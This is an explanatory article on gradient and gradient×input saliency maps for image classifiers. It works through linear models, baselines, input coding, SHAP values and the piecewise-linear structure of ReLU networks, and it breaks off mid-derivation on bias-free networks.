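# Gradient and gradient×input saliency maps: what each measures in linear and ReLU networks

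## The two maps and how they are computed

A saliency map assigns a number to every feature of a model's input, usually the pixels of an image, to measure how much that feature matters to the model's output. Researchers use these maps to check what an image classifier relies on. For example, a network that labels photographs "boat" may respond to the hull or to the water around it, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which. The two simplest kinds of map need only the derivative of the output with respect to the input. A gradient map shows that derivative for each feature. Gradient×input (read "gradient times input") multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. Names vary in the literature. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and several others, and calls the gradient map Vanilla Gradient.

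### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a score for each class, $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, for example, is a list of 12,288 numbers. The class scores are also called logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Scores can be negative and have no fixed scale, so most classifiers end with a softmax, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one and can serve as probabilities.

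The partial derivative $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score of class $c$ changes when feature $x_i$ changes very slightly and every other feature stays where it is. If the derivative is 6, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.06. The gradient map collects these derivatives for all features, at one particular input:

$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

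Gradient×input is then

$$A_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Both maps have as many entries as the input, so they can be displayed as images. Their entries can be positive or negative. Taking the absolute value of each entry in the gradient map gives the absolute gradient map, $|G_i(x)|$.

The gradient map measures sensitivity, the change in output per unit of a very small change in a feature. Gradient×input is meant to measure contribution, the part of the output that can be credited to a feature. A contribution can only be defined relative to a baseline, an input that represents the feature's absence. The formula for gradient×input contains no explicit baseline, but Ancona et al. (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that it implies a baseline of zero. A feature whose value is zero gets an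 entry of zero, whatever its derivative.

A neural network computes its class scores in layers. Each unit in a layer forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, adds a constant (its bias), and usually passes the result $z$ through a nonlinear function. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), that function is $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Its derivative is 1 where $z$ is positive and 0 where $z$ is negative.

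Backpropagation computes the derivatives by the chain rule, one layer at a time, starting at the output. During training, it differentiates the network's error with respect to the weights, which the training procedure then adjusts. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed, and backpropagation continues to the input to differentiate the class score with respect to the pixels.

Both maps can be computed by hand for a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and no biases. The first ReLU computes $\max(2x_1 - x_2, 0)$ and the second $\max(x_2 - x_1, 0)$, and the class score is three times the first plus four times the second. At the input $(2, 1)$, the weighted sums are 3 and −1, so the ReLU outputs are 3 and 0 and the class score is 9. The derivatives of the score with respect to the ReLU outputs are 3 and 4. With respect to the weighted sums they are 3 and 0, because the first ReLU is active and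 the second is inactive. Multiplying by the input weights gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ for $x_1$ and $3 \times (-1) = -3$ for $x_2$. The gradient map is therefore $(6, -3)$, and multiplying each entry by its input gives a gradient×input map of $(12, -3)$.

Image networks also contain other kinds of layer, whose backward rules are just as mechanical. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) write them out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A convolution slides one small set of weights across the image, and its backward step is a convolution with the same weights flipped. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so its backward step passes the whole derivative to the position that held that value and nothing to its neighbours. A ReLU has no derivative when its input is exactly zero, and the paper's rule passes back zero there too.

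### The computation, step by step

The first step is a forward pass, in which the network computes its scores for the image and the software stores which ReLUs were active. Gradient×input also depends directly on how the pixels are coded. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on zero-centred images, in which zero stands for an average value and a black pixel has a negative value. Ancona and colleagues scaled pictures of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1. The implied baseline of zero is then a mid-grey that hardly occurs in the picture, and over the whole background the product has the opposite sign to the derivative.

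The next step is to choose which output to differentiate. It can belong to any class, not only the predicted one, so an image that contains both a monkey and a spoon has a different map for each. It can also be either the class score (the logit) or the softmax probability. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, allows both, while *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines the two maps on the logit. Unlike the class score, the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) show that if a feature raises all class scores at the same rate, the derivative of the probability with respect to that feature is zero, however large the derivative of the class score. They favour the probability for most methods. Simonyan and colleagues had preferred the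 class score when they generated artificial images typical of a class, because it does not depend on the scores of other classes. Both choices are valid, but the resulting maps describe different quantities, so a reader needs to know which one a given map shows.

A single backward pass then yields the derivatives for all features, which is the main practical advantage of both maps. Changing the features one at a time and recording each effect would take a separate forward pass for every feature. For the small colour image above, that is 12,288 passes, or 4,096 if the three channels of a pixel change together. Ancona and colleagues mention running times of up to hours per image for methods of this kind.

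The two maps differ in one optional step, multiplying the gradient by the input. This tends to make the picture simpler and sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) caution in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the input can create an edge in the product even where the gradient map has none. They also note that the product can hide an object altogether. If black is coded as 0 and a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the product is still zero across the ball.

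A colour image now has three values per pixel, but a heatmap shows only one. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three. For gradient×input, the usual practice is to add the three signed values, which gives the contribution of the whole pixel. These rules can give very different results. If a pixel has derivatives of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 in red, green and blue, the maximum rule gives 0.5, the highest of the three sensitivities, while the sum gives 0, because brightening all three channels equally would not change the score. *There and Back Again* (2020) also includes the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) among the functions for this step, which gives about 0.65 here.

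Display choices don't change the derivative, but they can make two pictures of the same gradient look quite different. Ancona and colleagues show signed values as a heatmap, with red for features that push the output up and blue for features that push it down. They object to absolute values because these hide negative evidence. Smilkov and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the data. Where the digits are always white, a positive derivative is evidence for the class. In ordinary photographs the sign depends on the surroundings, so a dark ball on a bright background would have negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background positive ones. Absolute values gave them clearer pictures of such images. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have much larger derivatives than the rest and the map may otherwise be almost entirely black.

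### Where the maps come from

The use of a derivative to explain a single prediction is older than deep image networks. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed "explanation vectors", the derivatives of a class probability at one data point. With two classes, a positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability of the positive class, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect. (In their definition for many classes they differentiate the probability that the point does *not* belong to the predicted class, so the signs are the other way round.)

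Their main application was a model that predicts from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Over 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations had positive derivatives, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones. Epoxides tend to make a compound mutagenic, but their derivatives were just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them, which agrees with an established finding about steroids. This is decent evidence that the derivatives can carry real information, although it concerns general trends across compounds more than the correctness of any single vector. Baehrens and colleagues also noted that in the middle of a cluster, where the probability peaks, the derivative is zero even for the feature that decides the class.

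Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative to a deep network with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. Their map is the absolute gradient of the class score, with the maximum over colour channels. (The published pictures are averages of ten such maps, from cropped and mirrored versions of each image.) They argue for it by way of a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image as a list of numbers, $w_c$ a list of weights and $b_c$ a constant. There, they say, the magnitude of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

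$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The derivatives at $I_0$ thus take the place of the weights. On a second reading, a large derivative marks a pixel that needs to change the least to affect the score the most, which follows from the definition of a derivative. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" uses the maps to locate objects, on the expectation that such pixels lie on the object. The first reading, which treats the derivatives as weights, seems to me weaker except when all pixels have similar values, because a large weight on a pixel whose value is zero adds nothing to the score.

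 Multiplying by the input takes that value into account.

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) multiplied the gradient by the input to provide a comparison for their own method. They report that the product improves the maps substantially, and they justify it by the same Taylor expansion. Setting $x_i$ to zero changes the feature by $-x_i$, so the score should change by about $-x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, and gradient×input is the estimated loss in score. Their evidence for the improvement consists of example pictures from a network with 200 classes. The gradient panels show absolute values and the product panels show only positive values, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the multiplication from the effect of masking the negative values.

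### Two questions

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference between the maps with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity shows what makes an image more or less a car, while a decomposition of the score shows what makes it a car. For a single feature, sensitivity measures how a small change in the feature would affect the score, and decomposition measures how much the feature added to the score at its current value.

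The two maps can rank features in opposite orders, even in a model with two inputs. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an investor whose capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, whatever the sums, so an extra dollar adds almost ten times as much to the final capital if it goes into the second. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, gradient×input attributes \$105,000 of the final capital to the first and \$10,000 to the second.

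A pixel's gradient is easily misread as its contribution to the output. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), a study of networks that find blood vessels in medical scans, computes the signed gradient for each voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) and takes a negative value to mean that the voxel "decreases the output value of the logit". A negative gradient means only that making the voxel slightly brighter would lower the logit. If the voxel's value is zero, its contribution by gradient×input is zero, even though its gradient is negative.

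## Proof for linear models: coefficients and contributions

In a linear model, a few lines of algebra give both maps exactly. The model computes a class score by multiplying each feature by a fixed number, adding up the products and adding a constant:

$$S(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$$

The number $w_i$ is the coefficient, or weight, of feature $i$, and $b$ is the bias. If feature $i$ rises by $h$ while the others stay fixed, only the term $w_i x_i$ changes, and the score rises by $w_i h$. The change in score per unit of change in the feature is $w_i h / h = w_i$. The derivative is the limit of this ratio as $h$ goes to zero, and since $h$ has already cancelled, the limit is also $w_i$:

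$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i} = w_i$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x$, so a linear classifier has one gradient map per class, and that map is the same for a photograph of a boat as for a blank image. The coefficient also predicts the effect of large changes, which a derivative generally does not.

Multiplying by the input gives $A_i(x) = w_i x_i$, which does depend on the input. The entries add up to the score without its bias:

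$$\sum_i A_i(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i = S(x) - b$$

If every feature is zero, the score is $b$, so the right-hand side is also $S(x) - S(0)$. Gradient×input thus satisfies completeness, meaning that the contributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline (here, the zero input). Each entry also matches the result of occlusion, which replaces a feature by its baseline value and records the change in output. Setting $x_i$ to zero removes only the term $w_i x_i$ from the score, so occlusion gives exactly $w_i x_i$, regardless of which other features are already zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that several more elaborate attribution methods reduce to the same product in a linear model with a zero baseline.

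### A four-pixel example

Suppose a linear model with coefficients $w = (2, -1, 3, 0.5)$ and bias $b = -0.5$ scores a four-pixel picture, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The picture $x = (1, 1, 0, 0.2)$ has two white pixels, a black one and a dark grey one. Its score is $2 - 1 + 0 + 0.1 - 0.5 = 0.6$. The gradient map is $(2, -1, 3, 0.5)$, and gradient×input gives the contributions $(2, -1, 0, 0.1)$. The contributions sum to 1.1, the score minus the bias.

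The third pixel has the largest coefficient but contributes nothing to the score because it is black. Brightening it by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.3, more than the same change in any other pixel. If weights are read as importance, as Simonyan and colleagues read them, the third pixel is the most important one in every picture, even when it is black.

In the investment example of Ancona and colleagues, with coefficients of 1.05 and 10, the two maps rank the features in opposite orders. This reversal occurs whenever the first sum is more than about 9.5 times the second ($10/1.05$). (The paper prints \$1,000 as the contribution of the second investment, but only \$10,000 fits the total of \$115,000 that it also prints.)

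Two papers apply the terms "local" and "global" to this distinction in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it describes very small changes around the input, and gradient×input a global one because it compares the input with a baseline. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) call the coefficient global because it describes the whole model, and $w_i x_i$ local because it explains a single prediction. They too note that $w_i x_i$ implies a baseline of zero.

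### Shifting and rescaling the pixels

The implied baseline matters because the zero point of a pixel is a convention. Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes white 0 and black −1, and the picture becomes $(0, 0, -1, -0.8)$. This would lower every score by the sum of the coefficients, 4.5, so we raise the bias by 4.5, to 4.0, to compensate. The score for this picture is still $0 + 0 - 3 - 0.4 + 4.0 = 0.6$. The gradient map is also the same, because the coefficients haven't changed, but the contributions are now $(0, 0, -3, -0.4)$.

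| Values for black and white | Pixels | Gradient map | Bias | Gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0.2) | (2, −1, 3, 0.5) | −0.5 | (2, −1, 0, 0.1) |
| −1 and 0 | (0, 0, −1, −0.8) | (2, −1, 3, 0.5) | 4.0 | (0, 0, −3, −0.4) |
| 0 and 255 | (255, 255, 0, 51) | (0.0078, −0.0039, 0.0118, 0.0020) | −0.5 | (2, −1, 0, 0.1) |

The contributions of the two white pixels are now 0, and the black pixel's contribution has changed from 0 to −3. The two sets of contributions are consistent because they compare the picture's score of 0.6 with different reference scores. In the first coding, zero is black, so the contributions add up to the difference between 0.6 and −0.5, the score of an entirely black picture. In the second, zero is white, so they add up to the difference between 0.6 and 4.0, the score of an entirely white picture. The black pixel's contribution of −3 means that it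 lowers the score by 3 compared with a white pixel in the same position.

In general, adding a constant $m_i$ to each feature changes its contribution by $w_i m_i$, and the bias must become $b - w \cdot m$ to keep the output the same. The changes $w_i m_i$ don't depend on the picture, so the shift adds the same fixed image to every gradient×input map.

In the last row of the table, by contrast, the gradient map changes and gradient×input does not. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Multiplying the pixels by 255 means dividing the coefficients by 255 to keep the same scores, and the two factors cancel in gradient×input. The change in the gradient is harmless for pixels because every derivative shrinks by the same factor, so the pattern stays the same. But in data with mixed units, rescaling one input can change the ranking. If the investor records the first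 sum in thousands of dollars, its coefficient becomes 1,050, and the gradient now ranks the first investment above the second. The contributions are still \$105,000 and \$10,000.

A contribution relative to an explicit baseline $\bar{x}$, namely $w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, survives both operations as long as the baseline goes through them too. If the feature becomes $c x_i + d$, its coefficient becomes $w_i / c$ and

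$$\frac{w_i}{c}\big[(c x_i + d) - (c \bar{x}_i + d)\big] = w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property affine scale invariance. In their example, a model takes temperature as a feature, and the feature's attribution should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose the coefficient is 2 per degree Celsius, the temperature is 10 °C and the baseline is 0 °C. The contribution is 2 × (10 − 0) = 20. In Fahrenheit, the coefficient is about 1.11, the temperature is 50 and the baseline is 32, so the contribution is still 1.11 × (50 − 32) ≈ 20. Plain gradient×input gives 20 in Celsius but about 56 in Fahrenheit, because it always uses a baseline of zero, and 0 °F is about −18 °C.

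### An experiment with handwritten digits

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, applied the same shift to a neural network trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and learned from digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then made a copy that took the same digits with values between −1 and 0, and corrected only the biases of its first layer, by the rule $b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$. The rule for linear models works in this nonlinear network because it keeps every weighted sum in the first layer the same, and so everything that the later layers compute from those sums also stays the same.

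Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Their gradient maps were identical, but their gradient×input maps differed. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Its maps also differed between the networks when the baseline was zero, but agreed when the baseline was a black image (the lowest pixel value in the data).

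They then showed that a suitable shift can produce almost any gradient×input map. To get a chosen map $\hat{s}$ for one image $x$, they computed, pixel by pixel,

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{G(x)} - x$$

The shifted image is $x + m = \hat{s} / G(x)$, and its product with the gradient is $\hat{s}$. In the experiment, $\hat{s}$ was a hand-drawn cat, and the shift was limited to between −0.3 and 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The resulting heatmap shows a cat as the explanation for a digit. Integrated gradients failed even with the black baseline, because the cat-shaped shift moves each pixel by a different amount and a uniform baseline can't match it.

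Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method must satisfy "input invariance", meaning that if a transformation of the input doesn't change the model's behaviour, it shouldn't change the explanation either. They worry most about audio and language models, because anyone would notice a cat on top of a digit but could easily miss a similar distortion in a map of a sound recording.

The experiment shows convincingly that a gradient×input map should not be read without knowing how the inputs were coded. The evidence is mainly algebraic, since the second network has the same accuracy by construction. The experiment is weaker evidence that the second map is wrong. The strokes in these images are white, so in the shifted coding zero means white, and the map compares the digit with an all-white image. Few people would choose this comparison, but it is a legitimate one. The gradient map's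 success in the test is also weak evidence in its favour, because in a linear model the gradient does not depend on the input.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the comparison between the two baselines was unfair because the black baseline moves with the data and the zero baseline does not. When Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the digits, integrated gradients gave the original map again. Tan reports that this failed for a cross-shaped shift, which changes some pixels and leaves others alone. But the shape of the shift should not matter, because the terms $m_i$ cancel in $(x_i + m_i) - (\bar{x}_i + m_i)$, and the gradients along the line are also the same if the biases compensate exactly. The failure therefore more likely comes from how Tan set up that test than from the shift itself.

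### Choosing a baseline

To avoid the problem shown in the experiment, the user has to choose a baseline, state it, and transform it along with the data. Kindermans and colleagues themselves say that a reasonable choice depends on the domain and the task. Sundararajan and Najmi find this freedom useful. For example, if a bank's model refuses someone a loan, the baseline can have the applicant's age and differ only in things the applicant could change, such as a high school diploma. Age then gets a contribution of exactly zero, and the whole difference in score is attributed to features the applicant can change.

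Zero is often a poor baseline for tabular data. Chen and colleagues give a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0 and women as 1, gender contributes 0 to a man's prediction. If the coding is reversed, it contributes −10, although the model makes the same predictions. The gradient with respect to gender also changes sign, from 10 to −10.

They consider the average of each feature a reasonable baseline for linear models. If $\mu_i$ is the average of feature $i$, the contributions are $w_i (x_i - \mu_i)$, and the man in the example gets the same value under both codings. In the four-pixel picture, if each pixel's average brightness is halfway between black and white, the contributions are $(1, -0.5, -1.5, -0.15)$ in all three codings of the table. They sum to −1.15, the difference between the picture's score of 0.6 and the average picture's score of 1.75. The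 third pixel, which contributed nothing relative to black, now has the largest effect. One drawback of this baseline is that the average may never occur in the data, as with a person who is half male and half female. Another is that regions of an image that happen to resemble the average get small contributions.

### SHAP values and standardised coefficients

The expression $w_i (x_i - \mu_i)$ is also the SHAP value of feature $i$ in a linear model with statistically independent features, as Lundberg and Lee note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP is a widely used attribution method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each member receives the average increase in earnings when that member joins, taken over all the orders in which the group can assemble. In SHAP, the members are features,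 and the earnings of a set of features are the model's expected output when only those features are known.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give a short proof for the linear case. If the features are independent, knowing some of them says nothing about the rest, so the expected value of each unknown feature is its mean. The expected output when the features in a set $K$ are known is

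$$v(K) = b + \sum_{i \in K} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin K} w_i \mu_i$$

Adding feature $i$ to the set replaces $w_i \mu_i$ by $w_i x_i$ and raises the expected output by $w_i (x_i - \mu_i)$. The rise is the same whichever features are already in the set, so the average over all orders has the same value. The SHAP values sum to $S(x) - S(\mu)$. (Lundberg and Lee print $b$ as the constant to which the values are added. The correct constant is $b + w \cdot \mu$, the score at the mean, which equals $b$ only when $w \cdot \mu$ is zero.)

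Independence is a strong assumption, especially for neighbouring pixels. When features are correlated, knowing the value of one changes the expected values of the others, and this version of SHAP shares credit among them. Chen and colleagues show a linear model in which a feature with a coefficient of zero receives as much credit as the feature it correlates with. Such attributions can help someone who wants to know whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through other features, but they no longer describe the formula the model computes. Another version of SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from the data, regardless of the known ones. The expected value of a linear function depends only on the means of its inputs, so this version gives $w_i (x_i - \mu_i)$ whether or not the features are independent.

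The same expression links the two maps to standardised coefficients, which statisticians use to compare features with different units. To standardise a feature, one subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which gives $z_i = (x_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$. Putting $x_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i z_i$ into the linear model yields

$$S = \sum_i (w_i \sigma_i)\, z_i + (b + w \cdot \mu)$$

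The gradient with respect to $z_i$ is the standardised coefficient $w_i \sigma_i$, which is how much the score changes when the feature rises by one standard deviation. Some definitions also divide by the standard deviation of the output, which doesn't affect the ranking. Gradient×input is $w_i \sigma_i z_i = w_i (x_i - \mu_i)$. So if a model takes standardised inputs, its gradient map contains standardised coefficients, and its gradient×input map contains contributions relative to the mean.

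Across a dataset, the contributions of feature $i$ relative to its mean average zero and have a standard deviation of $|w_i| \sigma_i$. This is the size of the standardised coefficient, which therefore gives the typical size of the feature's contribution. A corner pixel that is black in nearly every image has a small standardised coefficient even if its raw coefficient is large. *Permutation importance*, which shuffles one feature's values among the examples and records how much the model's error grows, gives a similar ranking. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) cites a result that permutation importance follows the size of the coefficients in linear models with standardised features. None of these quantities shows that a feature is itself related to the target, because a model can also give a large coefficient to a suppressor variable, an unrelated feature that cancels noise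 in another one.

### One-hot inputs

Models of DNA and text often use one-hot inputs, in which each possible letter has its own feature. A position in a DNA sequence has four features, for A, C, G and T. The feature of the letter present is 1 and the other three are 0. Gradient×input is therefore zero for the three absent letters and, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, equals the gradient for the letter present. The plain gradient map has entries for all four letters. In a linear model, the entry for an absent letter minus the entry for the letter present is the change in score if the absent letter replaced it.

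One-hot inputs make the coefficients ambiguous in a way that ordinary pixels don't. The four features of a position always sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from all four coefficients and adding it to the bias doesn't change the score of any DNA sequence. Suppose the coefficients for A, C, G and T at one position are $(4, 5, 6, 5)$ and the bias is 0. Subtracting 5 gives $(-1, 0, 1, 0)$ with a bias of 5. An A contributes 4 in the first version and −1 in the second. This time the gradient map changes as well, although the input encoding is the same. Only the differences between letters, such as the 2 points between G and A, are the same in both versions.

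Shrikumar and colleagues advise subtracting the mean of the four coefficients at each position, as in the second version, because otherwise the contributions from some positions may be systematically too high or too low relative to others. In their networks they apply this correction to the first layer, where each unit takes input from several positions and each position has its own mean. An input of all zeros, which is not a possible DNA sequence, then gives each first-layer unit the weighted sum it would have on average if all four letters were equally likely at every position. The correction thus amounts to choosing an average letter as the baseline.

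The same freedom exists whenever the features satisfy a linear relation $a \cdot x = c$ for every input in the data. Adding $\lambda a$ to the coefficients and subtracting $\lambda c$ from the bias then changes no prediction on the data, for any number $\lambda$. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* uses the model $x_1 + x_2$ with two binary features that are always equal. On such data the model $2x_1$ makes the same predictions. For the input $(1, 1)$, the gradient and gradient×input are both $(1, 1)$ for the first model and both $(2, 0)$ for the second. When features are strongly correlated but not identical, many sets of coefficients are almost equally accurate, and Chen and colleagues mention ridge regression as a remedy. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 2 for the first model and 4 for the second, so it would favour the first.

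## Proof for ReLU networks: a linear model for each region

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU switches between active and inactive, the class score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, as in a linear model. Both results from the linear case therefore still hold, but the coefficients and the constant depend on which ReLUs are active.

### Weights and masks

Let $h_0 = x$ be the input and $h_l$ the list of outputs of hidden layer $l$. The layer's weighted sums are $z_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l$, where $W_l$ is its matrix of weights and $b_l$ its list of biases. For a given input, applying the ReLU to them has the same effect as multiplying each positive sum by 1 and every other sum by 0. If a diagonal matrix $M_l$, the mask, holds these ones and zeros, then

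$$h_l = M_l\,(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

The class score is $S = v \cdot h_L + c$, where $h_L$ is the last hidden layer, $v$ the output weights and $c$ the output bias. With two hidden layers, substituting one layer into the next gives

$$S(x) = v^T M_2 W_2 M_1 W_1\, x \; + \; v^T M_2 W_2 M_1 b_1 + v^T M_2 b_2 + c$$

The first term is linear in $x$ and the other three don't contain $x$ at all, except through the masks. For all inputs with the same masks, the network is thus a single affine function, $S(x) = w_P \cdot x + b_P$, where $P$ stands for the pattern of active units. Its gradient is

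$$G(x) = w_P = W_1^T M_1 W_2^T M_2\, v$$

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) gives the gradient in this form for any number of layers. Backpropagation computes the product from right to left, starting with the output weights.

A linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Inside it, the gradient map is constant, while each feature's gradient×input score is proportional to the feature's value. The region is also convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. It is convex because each unit's condition confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. In the first layer, the condition is on the sign of a weighted sum of the input features. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the second layer's sums are affine functions of the input, so their conditions also give flat boundaries. The same holds for every later layer.

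Most other layers of an image network fit into this scheme. Convolution and average pooling are matrix multiplications. A residual block adds its input $h$ to the result $g(h)$ of further layers, so its derivative is the derivative of $g$ plus the identity matrix. Max-pooling multiplies its input by a matrix with a single 1 in each row, and this matrix stays the same as long as the same positions hold the largest values. The regions of a network with max-pooling therefore also depend on which positions hold the largest values, with a border wherever two positions tie for the largest value.

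### A network with two units

The following network has two inputs, two ReLUs and two nonzero biases:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.5$$

At $(2, 1)$ the weighted sums are 2 and 1, so both units are active and the output is $4 - 1 + 0.5 = 3.5$. The gradient is twice the first unit's weights minus the second unit's weights, $2 \cdot (1, 1) - (1, -1) = (1, 3)$. Gradient×input is $(2, 3)$, which sums to 5. It omits the remaining −1.5, the bias share, which comes from the biases. The lines $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = x_2$ divide the plane into four regions.

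| Active units | Affine function | Input | Output | Gradient map | Gradient×input | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $x_1 + 3x_2 - 1.5$ | (2, 1) | 3.5 | (1, 3) | (2, 3) | −1.5 |
| First only | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5$ | (1, 2) | 4.5 | (2, 2) | (2, 4) | −1.5 |
| Second only | $-x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$ | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.2 | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Neither | $0.5$ | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

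The output is continuous at the borders, but the gradient jumps. At $(1.01, 0.99)$ both units are active, and at $(0.99, 1.01)$ only the first is. Between these points, the output changes only from 2.48 to 2.50, while the gradient map changes from $(1, 3)$ to $(2, 2)$ and gradient×input from $(1.01, 2.97)$ to $(1.98, 2.02)$. By either map, the second feature is about three times as important as the first on one side of the border and about equally important on the other.

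The network's output doesn't jump when a ReLU switches on or off, because the ReLU's output is zero at that point. But the ReLU's slope jumps between 0 and 1. If a single unit $j$ in a network of any depth switches on, the gradient changes by $\partial S / \partial h_j$ times the gradient of the unit's weighted sum. In the example, the second unit's contribution to the gradient is its input weights times its output weight of −1, which is $(-1, 1)$. Switching the unit off removes this contribution, so the gradient changes by $(1, -1)$.

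In the last row of the table both maps are zero, but the features still matter to the network, because raising each of them by 0.2 activates the first unit and lifts the output from 0.5 to 0.9. Shrikumar and colleagues stress that an inactive ReLU can still carry information. In their example, a network outputs 0.5 if both features are 0 and 0.1 if both are −1. When both are −1, the network's only ReLU is inactive, so both derivatives are zero even though the output is 0.4 lower than when both features are 0.

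### Exact explanations of one input and of a whole network

One forward pass and one backward pass give the exact linear model for any single input. The backward pass gives $w_P$, and subtracting $w_P \cdot x$ from the score gives $b_P$. Describing all the regions of a network is much harder, because the number of possible patterns doubles with each unit. A digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs has $2^{3072}$ possible patterns, though some may never occur.

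*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) rewrites the network exactly as a decision tree, with one linear model for each activation pattern. *REALM* (2026) treats the linear regions as too small and too numerous for a person to interpret, so it merges them into a few larger regimes in which the network is only approximately affine, and fits a simple model to each. These models are readable, but their coefficients are no longer the gradient at any particular input.

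A different proposal divides the linear model of a single region into smaller parts. In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) multiply out the product of weights and masks into a sum over paths. In the simplest case, a path takes one unit from each layer. It adds the product of the weights along it to the gradient if all its units are active, and nothing otherwise. Because the gradient adds up all active paths, opposite effects can cancel. Their small example can be written as

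$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 + 2) - 1, \qquad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4)$$

At $(1, 4)$ all three units are active and $y$ is 3. The path through $h_1$ has the gradient $(-1, 1)$ and the path through $h_2$ has $(-1, -1)$. They sum to the gradient map $(-2, 0)$, in which the second feature's coefficients cancel. Lim and colleagues regard such a mixture as inconsistent and select the path that supports the predicted class. Here that is the path through $h_1$, which gives the second feature a positive coefficient.

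The selected path describes part of the network's internal computation, so it shows a use of the second feature that is missing from the gradient map, which describes only the output. In this region, the second feature's contributions cancel and the network computes exactly $5 - 2x_1$, so small changes in that feature don't affect the output.

### Networks without biases

If a ReLU network has no biases, gradient×input accounts for the whole class score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove this in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* from the effect of rescaling the input. Multiply every feature by the same positive number $k$. The weighted sums in the first layer grow by the factor $k$, and their signs stay the same. Since $\max(kz, 0) = k \max(z, 0)$, the ReLU outputs also grow by $k$, and so does everything in the later layers. Max-pooling has the same property.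 Hence

$$f(kx) = k f(x) \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ gives $\nabla f(kx) \cdot x = f(x)$. Setting $k = 1$,

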